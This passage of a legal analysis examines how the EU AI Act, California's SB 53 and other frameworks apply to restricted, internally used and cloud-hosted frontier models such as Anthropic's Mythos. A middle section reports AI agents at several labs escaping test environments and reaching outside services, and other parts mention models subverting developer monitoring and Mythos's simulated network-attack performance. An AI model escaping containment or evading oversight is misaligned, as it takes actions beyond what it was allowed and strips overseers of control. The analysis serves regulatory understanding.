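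A few members of a private online forum also gained access to the model on the day of the announcement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Their access hardly affects whether the trigger is met, because a developer does not supply a model to people who enter without permission.

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos because strong enough safeguards against misuse did not yet exist. As far as Anthropic knew in June, no other developer had them either. Such safeguards are hard to build because defenders and attackers need many of the same skills. Outside tests support the concern. CMS reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, tested models on a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. Mythos completed an average of 22 steps and the next best model 16. No other model had ever finished the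 simulation. The institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems.

#### What European authorities could see

The British institute had tested the model by mid-April, while EU bodies had much less information. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that Politico interviewed officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe. Only Germany's agency confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model. The AI Office was in regular contact with Anthropic under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which the company had signed, but the Commission did not answer when asked whether the office had access to Mythos.

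In May a Commission spokesman said the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times. Schaefer (2026), in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, reported that the Commission had sought access for weeks without success, while OpenAI was sharing its own cyber model with EU authorities. Withholding access may not have been entirely Anthropic's decision, because the White House opposed wider access on security grounds. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher, suggested to Schaefer that the company might be choosing testers with a proven record and limiting the risk of leaks.

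The AI Office could not yet compel anyone to provide access. Its director, Lucilla Sioli, told members of the European Parliament that those powers would begin in August, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*. So even if Anthropic had obligations for this model, the Commission could not yet enforce them.

#### The competing readings

Laura Caroli, a researcher who helped draft the AI Act, told Politico that the EU had been sidelined because the model was not on the market. She said Anthropic would have faced binding obligations if the model had been. According to CMS's description of the code of practice, one of these was to finish assessing systemic risks before placing the model on the EU market, and to go ahead only if the remaining risk was acceptable.

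Caroli's reading is correct if "the market" means the Union market and nobody there received access from Anthropic. It is much weaker if it relies on the model being closed to the public, for the reasons that apply to the Danish shipping line. The answer therefore depends on where the first participants were. The announcement did not name the 40 or more additional organisations or state in which countries the launch partners' staff would use the model. Several of those partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, have offices in the Union. A single European participant, or a contract covering a partner's European engineers, could have been enough to place the model on the Union market.

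CMS was unsure whether the EU had any authority over the model, and noted that someone might use a geo-blocked model to attack software in Europe. It added that Anthropic could probably rely on the carve-out for research, testing and development, because Project Glasswing was unlikely to count as testing in real-world conditions. That reasoning is open to doubt, because participants were scanning software they actually run and, according to Anthropic, found more than 10,000 serious flaws in it. If the scanning was not real-world testing because it was actual security work, it is hard to call it research on the model either.

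The output clause might have applied on its wording, because participants were repairing software used worldwide and use of the results in Europe was foreseeable from the start. But it would have had little practical effect in April, because the transparency duties for AI systems did not begin until August and the duties for high-risk systems were due even later. The clause would not clearly have required an assessment of the model's systemic risks at any date.

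The Commission took no public position, and its spokesman said that it was examining the possible implications under EU law. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) discusses a further argument, that some models used only inside a company count as placed on the market, in relation to a later incident at OpenAI. The Commission could also designate a model as posing systemic risk, which CMS thought possible even without an evaluation. However, designation determines which duties a provider of the model owes, and does not turn a developer that has stayed off the Union market into a provider.

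The position was easier in California. SB 53's exception for developing or evaluating the model probably did not cover the participants, though it would cover a body such as the British institute. Most of the evidence points to ordinary use, even though Anthropic also planned to share what it learned. The participants used the model to secure their own software and kept the results, and Anthropic chose them largely because an attack on that software would be so damaging. The classification made little practical difference, because Anthropic published a system card with its safety tests with the announcement. If the card contained everything SB 53 requires, Anthropic had met the duty whether or not the preview was a deployment.

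#### How access widened

In late May, Commission officials planned a visit to San Francisco to ask for access, according to Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Days later, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would join Project Glasswing. On 2 June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, all of which first had to meet its security requirements. Anthropic did not list the countries, but it became harder to maintain that the model was not on the Union market as the group grew and became more international.

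One week later the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, for general use. Axios noted that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had judged no existing safeguards sufficient. Existing users of the preview moved to Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions. The US government then suspended all access to both models through an export-control directive. When the government lifted the controls, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations with its approval. For a time, access to the models in Europe depended on American export law, regardless of what the AI Act required.

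On 10 September a Commission spokesman confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). By November, security teams and life scientists could apply through Anthropic's verification programmes to use Mythos 5.2, which cost about a third as much as the preview.

Mythos 5.2 is still a restricted product, but it shares an underlying model with Fable 5.2, and the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to that underlying model. Offering Fable 5.2 in the Union is therefore enough to trigger the duties for both products. Fable's safeguards also do not take the model out of the systemic-risk category. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission rejects the argument that a highly capable model should not be classified this way if its provider has reduced the risks.

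## A developer's own use of its model

When a developer lets only its own staff use a model, there is no customer, contract or price. If a law's duties begin only when somebody outside the company receives the model, the developer may never have to meet them, however capable the model is and however much work it does.

Most leading models are held in-house for some time before release. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it to the public. He also cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. Internal versions may also have fewer safeguards. According to Kwon and Casper, developers often give their researchers "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let internal systems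 edit experimental code or start training runs.

California and New York laws include duties specifically for internal use. China's 2023 measures do not cover it. The EU AI Act does not clearly state whether it covers internal use, so the answer depends on how its general definitions are read.

### From own use to the EU market

Suppose a Californian developer connects a new general-purpose model to its code and software tools, and engineers in its Dublin office work with the result every day. Nobody outside the company has access. Pistillo's main argument for applying the Act runs as follows:

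1. The model and its tools together form an AI system. Nothing in the definition in Article 3(1) depends on whether the users are employees or customers.
2. The developer has put the system into service. Article 3(11) covers supply "for own use in the Union", and Pistillo takes "supply", which the Act does not define, to mean making available.
3. The Act therefore applies to the developer. Article 2(1)(a) covers providers that put systems into service in the Union, wherever those providers are established.
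4. The developer has also placed the model on the market. Under recital 97, this is how the law should treat a model once its provider has built it into its own system and put that system into service.
5. The duties for general-purpose models apply, in addition to any duties for the system.

The first three steps are well supported because Article 3(11) expressly mentions own use. But they achieve little on their own, because the Act's heaviest duties for AI systems concern high-risk uses such as hiring, and a tool for writing code is not normally one. The duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply to models, so they depend on step 4.

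Pistillo supports step 4 by arguing that a bare model can do very little. To do research or write software for the company, it needs computing power, data, tools and permissions, and adding these makes it part of a system. If he is right, few models that do real work in-house would escape the law.

He adds that, on the opposite reading, the Act would oddly apply to internal systems built on narrow, weaker models but not to those built on the most capable ones. This argument is less persuasive, because the result follows only if the internal system falls outside the Act along with its model. An opponent can accept that the Act covers the system and dispute only whether the separate duties for the model apply.

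### Other routes under Article 2(1)

Pistillo also considers a broader reading of "placing on the market" that would cover a company's internal business use. Article 3(10) refers to supply for use on the Union market "in the course of a commercial activity", and a company's own business is arguably such an activity. The EU's deforestation regulation defines a similar phrase to include use in the trader's own business. But this reading would leave "putting into service" with almost no separate role, and Pistillo concedes that courts may reject it for that reason.

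Article 2(1)(b) applies the Act to deployers located in the Union. The Dublin engineers use the system under the company's authority, so the company is a deployer there as well as a provider. Article 2(1)(c) would apply if only staff in California ran the system but colleagues in Dublin used the research it produced. Both provisions concern AI systems, however, so neither clearly triggers the duties for models.

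### The carve-out for internal processes

Recital 97 also contains the most direct objection to step 4. It states that the duties for models should "in any case" not apply when a provider uses its own model for "purely internal processes", provided those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect the rights of natural persons. Pistillo quotes this sentence in a footnote but does not discuss it.

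A model that drafts the agenda for staff meetings would probably qualify for the carve-out, but one that ranks job applicants would not, because it affects their rights. The Dublin coding tool is harder to classify. If its code goes into a chatbot that the company sells, the company can argue that the tool is useful but not essential, since engineers could write the code themselves. That argument weakens as the company relies more on the tool. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code, and a company with that level of reliance would struggle to call its coding model inessential.

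A model used only to help design the next one is further removed from any product, so the carve-out fits it better. But Pistillo singles out this use as potentially concerning because each model could help build a more capable successor.

The carve-out also supports part of Pistillo's case. If internal use could never place a model on the market, the legislature would have had no reason to exempt some of it. The carve-out implies that the duties apply when an internal process is essential to a product or affects people's rights. The Commission's guidelines are consistent with this, since they treat some internal uses as placing a model on the market.

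### The research exemptions

Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that have scientific research and development as their "sole purpose", provided they were "specifically developed" for it and entered service only for it. A developer might claim this exemption for a model that automates its AI research. Pistillo thinks the exemption is much narrower, because "sole" rules out a model with any other purpose and "specifically developed" rules out a general model that the company later assigns to research. Recital 25 keeps other systems within the Act even if they are used for research, and it deals separately with "product-oriented" research.

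The Act defines neither scientific nor product-oriented research, so Pistillo looks to REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research includes improving a production process, even at full scale. Pistillo draws two tests from this:

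- **Scale.** Scientific research happens in controlled, laboratory-like conditions. One example is a "model organism", a model that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw so that they can study it.
- **Purpose.** Scientific research does not aim at better products. Reverse-engineering a small model to learn how it computes would qualify, while work on using the company's chips more efficiently would not.

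Neither test draws a clear line. Pistillo points out that the Large Hadron Collider is huge but plainly scientific, and that the EU's data protection regulation describes scientific research broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work. Purpose can also change, since a general finding about how models learn may end up in the next product. Nobody has proposed a computing equivalent of the one-tonne limit.

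Unlike Article 2(6), which concerns work done with a model, Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development work on a system or model before it is on the market or in service. On Pistillo's reading, this exemption ends when internal deployment begins, because deploying a system internally is a way of putting it into service. Someone who believes that internal use never counts as placing on the market or putting into service would read the same words as exempting everything the company does before release. Article 2(8) cannot settle this dispute, because its scope depends on when the model entered the market or the system entered service.

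Developers also use models while still developing them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Pistillo quotes, describes "provisional internal use and evaluation" of several snapshots during late-stage training. Article 3(63) excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before market entry, but recital 97 limits the exclusion to models used for that "sole purpose". A snapshot that staff also use for ordinary work would not qualify under the recital, though the article's wording might still exclude it.

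### The weakest steps

The weakest legal step is the move from system to model. Articles 2(1)(a) and 3(11) refer to putting systems into service, but not models. Articles 2(6) and 2(8) do refer to putting models into service, but they create exemptions, not duties. Only recital 97 fills this gap. Pistillo cites a 1989 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice for the principle that a recital may help to interpret a rule. But elsewhere he rejects a generous reading of recital 109 because a recital cannot depart from the articles, and a company could use the same principle against step 4. The best reply is that recital 97 only explains what "placing on the market" means for a model inside a system, which leaves the articles unchanged. That is plausible, but no court has ruled on it.

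In practice, the location step is the easiest to avoid. Article 3(11) requires own use "in the Union", and Pistillo acknowledges that this phrase is unclear. If the developer gives access only to staff in California, it has not obviously put anything into service in Europe, and step 4 depends on it having done so. A company could stay outside the Act by switching off access for its European offices, although engineers there would lose the tool.

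The carve-out further weakens Pistillo's argument where a model only supports research. The argument is strongest where European staff use the model to build or run a product already on sale.

### The first enforcement test

In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks by using software) left test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's agent reached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's model reached three outside organisations. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google disclosed a similar incident in September.

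In August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Chinese legal commentary, 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating the two companies over the incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests.

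Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, confirmed on 14 October that the office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that she did not name the companies. By late November the Commission was asking both companies how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected and how their safety practices had changed, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

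On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson responded that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission had not found that OpenAI or Anthropic broke the law.

#### The dispute over testing

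Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thought it a stretch to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase. But the official said that the Act becomes enforceable if a model leaves the test environment and then affects the EU market, and that this had happened with Hugging Face.

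The official's rule is hard to find in the Act's text. The definitions of market entry depend on supply and do not mention effects on the market, and a developer whose agent escapes has not supplied it to anyone. The official may be describing what the Act ought to cover, or how the Commission intends to set its priorities, but a court would look for a provision that supports the rule.

The Commission has a better argument from how long the duties last. It told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks across the model's whole lifecycle, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Bloomberg's sources similarly said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The strength of this argument depends on what the company did with the model:

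- If the company later released the model in the Union, it became the model's provider. The Commission can then argue that the company's duties included assessing risks properly during testing.
- If the company never released the model but its European staff used it for ordinary work, the result depends on Pistillo's argument and the carve-out for internal processes.
- If the company only tested the model and then retired it, Articles 2(8) and 3(63) apply most clearly, and the Commission would need something like the official's theory.

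Published accounts do not establish which of these describes the OpenAI model. Bot Mutiny places the incidents before the models reached the EU market, which suggests that the models were later placed on it. 虎嗅网 says OpenAI's models are in internal testing and that there is no plan to release them.

The Commission seems to believe that some duties cover tests. According to Soares, it has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about an incident in May, when OpenAI's models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software code. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts do not clearly agree on how the AI Office can use its powers before a company has finished testing a model.

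Even if the Act applies, its remedies may not work well, because an order to restrict or withdraw a model achieves little when the model was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin also warned that a provider could say it had shut the model down and moved to another. He suggested that regulators clarify which precautions they can require, such as limits on internet access until the company has solved the safety problem.

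### Internal use in the state laws

California's SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer supplies a model to a third party, but it regulates internal use separately. Under the text that AGORA reproduces, a large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering.

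The developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, either quarterly or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. This wording determines when the developer reports but not how often it assesses, so a company whose framework calls for one internal assessment a year might have nothing to send in the other three quarters. Only staff with a specific need to know may see the summaries, and California's public records law does not apply to them.

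#### The word "extensively"

The framework must also explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". Kwon and Casper point out that neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act defines "extensively". It might refer to how long or how much the model is used, how closely it is integrated with other systems, or how much people rely on its outputs. Use can be extensive by one of these measures and not by another. If 2,000 employees use a model to polish their emails, the use is extensive by headcount, but it probably poses less risk than a single agent that has one user and permission to start training runs.

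The gap matters less than Kwon and Casper suggest. SB 53 uses the word "extensive" only in the provision about reviewing decisions, whereas they describe extensive use as the threshold that triggers regulatory obligations. The duties to manage internal risk and send summaries apply to internal use of any extent. The developer also writes the framework, so it can define "extensive" there, where the public can read the definition. The practical danger is that a developer leaves the word vague and uses a model widely before reviewing the risks.

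#### Incidents inside the company

SB 53's duty to report critical safety incidents covers internal use, and the state's reporting form must ask whether an incident was associated with internal use. But the law defines these incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model can count without injury, but only if the model uses it to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. If an agent entered another company's systems, injured nobody and caused damage well below the catastrophic level, the developer might have nothing to report.

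New York's internal-use duties are nearly identical to California's, according to Kwon and Casper, but developers must report an incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days. Huxiu (虎嗅网) notes that Illinois's law covers internal use indirectly, through risk assessments of that use and a yearly outside audit.

### The federal AIREA proposal

Members of the US Congress introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, or AIREA, on 29 September 2025. Kwon and Casper identify a mismatch between whom the bill covers and what it prohibits.

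Section 3(7) covers anyone who develops an advanced AI system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce". Section 4(a) requires these developers, whether or not they deploy the system, to take part in a federal evaluation programme and hand over materials on request, including code, training data and model weights. Section 4(b) bars a developer from deploying a system if it has not complied. But section 3(8) defines "deploy" as releasing a system or giving access to it "outside the custody of the developer".

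Suppose a company trains a model with 10^26 FLOP and uses it only to automate its own research. Kwon and Casper think the company would arguably have to take part in the programme, if its research counts as use in commerce. If it refused, the ban on deployment would not affect it, because the model never leaves its custody. The Department of Energy could ask for the weights, but only if it knew the model existed.

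AIREA's custody test and California's "third party" test can also give different results when an outside consultant uses a model on the developer's premises. The consultant is a third party, so the access would count as deployment under SB 53 unless its main purpose was developing or evaluating the model. Under AIREA, the developer could argue that the model never left its custody.

### Three gaps in four frameworks

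Kwon and Casper compared AIREA with the EU AI Act and its code of practice, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. They found three gaps, which they call scope ambiguity, static compliance and information asymmetry. The table summarises their findings.

| Framework | Does it cover internal use? | When must the developer look again? | What does the regulator learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Arguably, once a model is part of a system in use in the Union | When the model's risks or abilities change materially, in the provider's own judgement | Serious incidents and a high-level framework; detailed model reports only when a model goes on the market |
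| SB 53 | Yes, but "extensively" has no definition | At quarterly and yearly intervals; the developer decides which changes to a model require disclosure | Confidential summaries and incident reports, without the underlying data |
| RAISE Act | As in California, for models with a link to New York | As in California | As in California, plus the identity of large developers |
| AIREA | The duty to cooperate does; the ban on deployment does not | No clear point, because the bill treats deployment as a single event | Code, data and weights, if officials know whom to ask |

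The second gap exists because internal models can change without a release. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then retrains, connects to new tools and adapts to new tasks every day in February. By March its abilities may be very different, although the company never considered any single change important enough to disclose. The company may also have made several variants that each developed differently. California's quarterly summary would eventually cover some of this, but only if the company had assessed the system again.

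The EU's code ties reassessment to events, such as giving the model more tools or computing power when it runs. This suits a changing model better than a fixed date, but the provider decides whether its earlier safety case still holds.

The information gap is the most serious of the three because it makes the other two hard to detect. A regulator needs to know a model's size and use to determine whether the law covers it, but may have no power to demand those facts until it has established that the law applies. New York's filing requirement identifies the large developers but not the models they run internally. In the EU, the public learned of the summer's test incidents because the companies disclosed them. Companies have less reason to disclose ordinary internal use that harms nobody outside the company.

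Kwon and Casper published their comparison in January 2026, before Illinois passed its law and before the Commission could enforce the AI Act's duties for models. The AI Office can now request information about internal models, but it will only send requests to companies it already knows about.

### The case for leaving research free

Safety research often needs models that no company would release. Researchers train models with hidden flaws to test whether safety training removes them, and they remove safeguards to measure what a model can do. If the law required a complete risk assessment before anyone could use such a model, it would delay the experiments developers use to learn how to assess risk.

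Many of the duties also depend on a stable product. A team that changes its model every day cannot usefully record the model's intended uses or supported languages, and would have to assess whether each change was substantial. Kwon and Casper accept that a single use of a model can be both operational work and part of its development. They warn that a badly drawn boundary could burden legitimate research and discourage useful experiments. In Europe there is also a constitutional argument, since Article 179 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union makes strengthening the Union's scientific and technological bases an objective.

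Research exempt from AI law would still be subject to other laws. Bot Mutiny reports that a non-profit has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident under California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the case completely without merit. The US Federal Trade Commission has reportedly demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Defenders of the exemption can argue that these laws already penalise the harm, whatever stage of development the model had reached.

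Lawsuits usually follow damage and give regulators no warning of it. Gori raised a further problem with the EU's Product Liability Directive, which lets manufacturers argue in their defence that a product left their control against their will. If that defence succeeds whenever an agent escapes, liability will do little to encourage better containment.

The case for an exemption also depends on research staying contained. Pistillo suggests that the law may regulate scientific research more lightly because controlled conditions limit the harm from an accident. The incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show that test conditions do not always limit that harm. They weaken the case for exempting tests in which an agent can reach outside systems, but hardly affect the case for a small model on an isolated computer. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, told Soares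 that he preferred clearer rules and dissuasive fines to a ban on research.

A duty's burden on researchers also depends on when they must comply. SB 53 lets a team use a model internally and requires the company to send a confidential summary later, so it delays few experiments. New York's repealed text would have imposed its duties before staff could put a model to ordinary use. Its exception for training, developing and evaluating models would have protected much research, but companies would have had to decide in advance which internal projects qualified.

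## Models offered through cloud platforms and other intermediaries

When a developer uses its own model in-house, only one company could owe the legal duties. A hospital that buys an AI note-taking assistant may depend on four companies: the laboratory that trained the model, the cloud company that runs it, the software firm that built the assistant, and the reseller that sends the invoices. The laboratory knows how it trained the model but may never see the hospital's requests, while the cloud company that has the logs may know nothing about the training data.

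The definition of a provider in Article 3(3) of the EU AI Act works well when one company develops or commissions a model and markets it under its own name. When several companies divide this work, the definition may fit the wrong company or none of them.

### Who counts as the provider

In paragraph 51 of its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission applies the definition to three kinds of shared work:

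- A developer uploads its model to an online repository that another company hosts. The developer is the provider.
- A company has a second firm develop a model on its behalf, then places the model on the market. The company that commissioned the model is the provider.
- A consortium has several organisations develop a model for it. The coordinator is usually the provider, but the consortium itself may be, depending on the facts.

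A company that commissions a model should make sure the contract gives it the training records, because it will need them to write the documentation. Consortium members can choose their coordinator, which gives them some say over who is responsible for the model. A small foundation chosen as coordinator may never have seen the data each member contributed and may be unable to pay a large fine.

Paragraphs 57 to 59 cover companies that build someone else's model into their own AI system. The developer is normally the model's provider even if only the finished system enters the Union, as in the earlier example of the Canadian recruitment software. But if the developer has clearly excluded the Union market, the integrator becomes the model's provider.

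Under the normal rule, a developer becomes a provider on the day its customer starts selling in Spain, which it may not hear about until later. It should already have appointed a representative in the Union by that day, because Article 54 requires developers from outside the EU to do so before they place a model on the market. A cautious developer will therefore put an exclusion in every contract it signs outside Europe, whether or not it has any view about European sales.

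### What the integrator takes on

An integrator that becomes the provider owes duties for a model it did not train. The table lists these duties, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, and shows which the integrator could perform without the developer's help. The last three duties apply only to models with systemic risk.

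| Duty | Integrator with a copy of the weights | Integrator with API access only |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, including the training process and test results | Can test the model, but cannot reconstruct its training | The same, with more limited tests |
| Copyright policy, including respect for rights holders' opt-outs | Can write a policy, but cannot apply it to training that is over | The same |
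| Public summary of the training content | No | No |
| Evaluating the model and reducing systemic risks | Largely, with enough skill and computing power | In part, since it cannot inspect or change the weights |
| Tracking and reporting serious incidents | Only those it learns of, mostly in its own product | The same |
| Cybersecurity for the model and its infrastructure | For its own copy | No, because the model runs on the developer's servers |

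The integrator can't produce the training summary or much of the technical documentation without the developer's help. Article 53(1)(b) requires a model's provider to give information to companies that build systems on it, but a developer that has excluded the Union is not the provider, so it doesn't owe the integrator that information. The integrator is also worse off than a company that modifies a model enough to become its provider, because the Commission limits that company's documentation duties to the modification.

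A defender of the rule could reply that the integrator chose the model, and if it cannot document that model, it can use another or stay out of Europe. The Commission's stated aim is that all general-purpose models used in the Union should comply, and on this view a duty the integrator cannot meet works as a ban on selling the product. That may be sensible, but an explicit ban would be clearer to the integrator than requiring documents it cannot write.

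The legal basis is weaker than the policy argument. The integrator has neither developed the model nor had it developed, so it does not meet the first condition in Article 3(3). Recital 97 does not solve this problem, because it concerns a provider that builds its own model into its own system. An integrator facing a fine could argue that only the Commission's non-binding guidelines make it a provider. If a court agreed, the excluded model might have no provider.

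### Meta's licence for multimodal Llama

Meta offers its Llama models for download, including multimodal ones, which handle images as well as text. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds the licence for the multimodal models from individuals domiciled in the European Union and companies with their principal place of business there. The policy gives no reason. Meta had placed the same restriction on Llama 3.2, and Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* quotes a notice on the model repository Hugging Face that Meta had "disallowed access to this model in the EU".

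The exclusion is a contract term backed by a technical block, but the policy exempts "end users of a product or service that incorporates any such multimodal models". According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, a company based outside the EU may therefore sell products in the EU that contain the models, and its customers there may use them. The company may even have developers in its EU offices work with the models.

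Meta restricts licensees by their main place of business, but the Commission's test is where people distribute and use the model. Under paragraph 59, an exclusion must cover the model's integration into systems intended for the Union market, and Meta expressly permits that integration. If the Canadian company built its recruitment software on multimodal Llama, Meta would probably remain the model's provider once the software went on sale in Spain.

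The restriction could also affect Meta's deadline. Llama 3.2 came out in September 2024. If a product containing one of the Llama 3.2 multimodal models reached the Union before 2 August 2025, Meta has until August 2027 to bring that model into compliance. If the first such product arrived later, the duties applied immediately. A developer that delays a model's arrival in the Union can therefore lose the transition period.

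Tencent's (2025) licence for Hunyuan Image 3.0, an image generator, comes closer to a full exclusion. It opens by stating that it does not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. A Canadian company that sold a product in Spain containing the model would apparently have no licence to do so. Tencent would therefore have a much better argument that the Canadian company, as the integrator, was the provider.

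### Four arrangements

#### A cloud marketplace

Suppose a Californian laboratory lists a model in a cloud company's catalogue, and a Dutch insurer uses it through the cloud company's API. The laboratory is normally the provider. The Commission counts a cloud service as a way of placing a model on the market, and listing one in a catalogue resembles uploading it to a repository. The laboratory also has the training records, so it can write the documentation.

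The duties that concern use are harder to meet. On Amazon's Bedrock, for example, model developers cannot enter the accounts where their models run or see customers' requests. The provider of a model with systemic risk must nevertheless report serious incidents and protect the model's physical infrastructure. The Commission counts serious security breaches, including the theft of a model's weights, as reportable incidents. If someone stole the weights from the cloud company's servers, the provider might find out only if the cloud company told it. The provider can perform these duties only if its contract obliges the cloud company to report breaches and meet security standards.

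The result is less certain if the laboratory has excluded the Union and the cloud company sells access there anyway. Paragraph 59 makes an integrator the provider, but the cloud company did not develop the model and may not have integrated it into anything. The company would at least be a distributor if it were reselling an AI system, but the Act defines importers and distributors only for systems, and under recital 97 a model on its own is not an AI system.

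That leaves the Dutch insurer, if it builds the model into its own claims software, but applying paragraph 59 to it would give the duties to the company that knows least about the model. The Commission would do better to argue that an exclusion is not "clear and unequivocal" if the laboratory knows about the European sales and keeps accepting its share of the revenue.

#### A white-label product

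A white-label product is one that a company buys from its maker and sells under its own brand. Suppose a French laboratory supplies an existing model to a Polish telecoms company, which sells it to businesses as its own. The laboratory developed the model, but the product carries only the Polish company's name.

Paragraph 57 resolves this by treating the first supply as the placing on the market. The laboratory made that supply when it provided the model to the Polish company, presumably under its own name, so the laboratory is the provider. It knows how the model was trained, so none of the duties is impossible for it to meet. But the Polish company's customers may not know whose model they are using, so they may be unable to find the public summary of the model's training content.

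If the telecoms company instead orders a new model and the laboratory trains it on the company's behalf, the telecoms company is the provider and needs the laboratory's records. Two products that look identical to customers can therefore have different providers because of when and why the parties signed their contract. Under Article 25 of the Act, a company that puts its name on an existing high-risk AI system becomes its provider. The Act has no equivalent rule for models.

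#### A separate company that sells access

A corporate group can train models in one company and sell access through another. Meta uses a version of this structure for Llama. Under the *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), licensees in the European Economic Area or Switzerland contract with Meta Platforms Ireland Limited, and everyone else contracts with Meta Platforms, Inc. Both companies use the Meta name, so the trademark criterion in Article 3(3) does not help distinguish them.

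If the sales company commissioned the model, it is the provider under paragraph 51. If it only resells a model that its sister company developed, the provider appears to be the sister company under paragraph 57, at least where the sales company is in the Union. A sales company outside the Union that resells bare API access to Europeans raises the same problem as the cloud marketplace. But an exclusion clause between two companies under common control would carry little weight if the group had always planned to sell in Europe.

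The sales company may have no training records, but the group can supply them, so the company can still meet its duties. The greater risk is that the group arranges for a company with few assets to be the provider. The maximum fine can depend on turnover, so it could be lower if the Commission may count only that company's turnover and not the whole group's.

The July 2026 amendment closes a related gap in supervision. The AI Office already had exclusive power to supervise an AI system when the same provider had developed both the system and the general-purpose model it is based on. Under recital 31, this power should also cover providers within the same undertaking, with exceptions for certain sectors. A group can therefore no longer move most of its systems to national supervisors by putting the model and the system in different companies, although the change does not make those companies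 a single provider.

#### Open weights on an unrelated host

Suppose a developer in Singapore publishes weights that anyone in the Union may download. An Estonian company that has never dealt with the developer runs a copy and sells access. The developer is the provider because it placed the model on the market by uploading it. The Estonian company is making available a model that is already on the market.

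The developer has the training records but little chance of learning how the host's customers use the model. Meta tells licensees that it cannot see their inputs or outputs unless they send or publish them. If the model has systemic risk, the developer can report only the incidents that others tell it about. Protecting the weights from theft makes little sense when anyone may copy them, and the developer cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

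If the Singaporean developer had excluded the European Union, the Estonian host would become the provider by building a chatbot on the model, but it would have no source for the training summary. If the host sold only API access, there might be no provider, as with the cloud marketplace.

Under Meta's terms, a German company could not host multimodal Llama, but an American company could sell German customers a product containing it. The terms are less clear on whether a French software firm that builds its own product on the American company's API is an "end user" or needs a licence that Meta does not grant. Tencent's (2025) licence for Hunyuan 3D 2.0 addresses hosting more directly and treats anyone who uses the model "via any Hosted Service" as having accepted its terms.

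### Open source as a delivery choice

A developer can also reduce its EU duties by releasing the model under a free and open-source licence. It then does not have to write the technical documentation, prepare information for integrators or appoint a representative in the Union, but it still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, which include the most capable models.

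The developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the developer may not charge for any of this. The table shows how the Commission's guidelines apply to common release terms.

| Release terms | Exempt? |
|---|---|
| Free download for any use, with credit to the developer | Yes |
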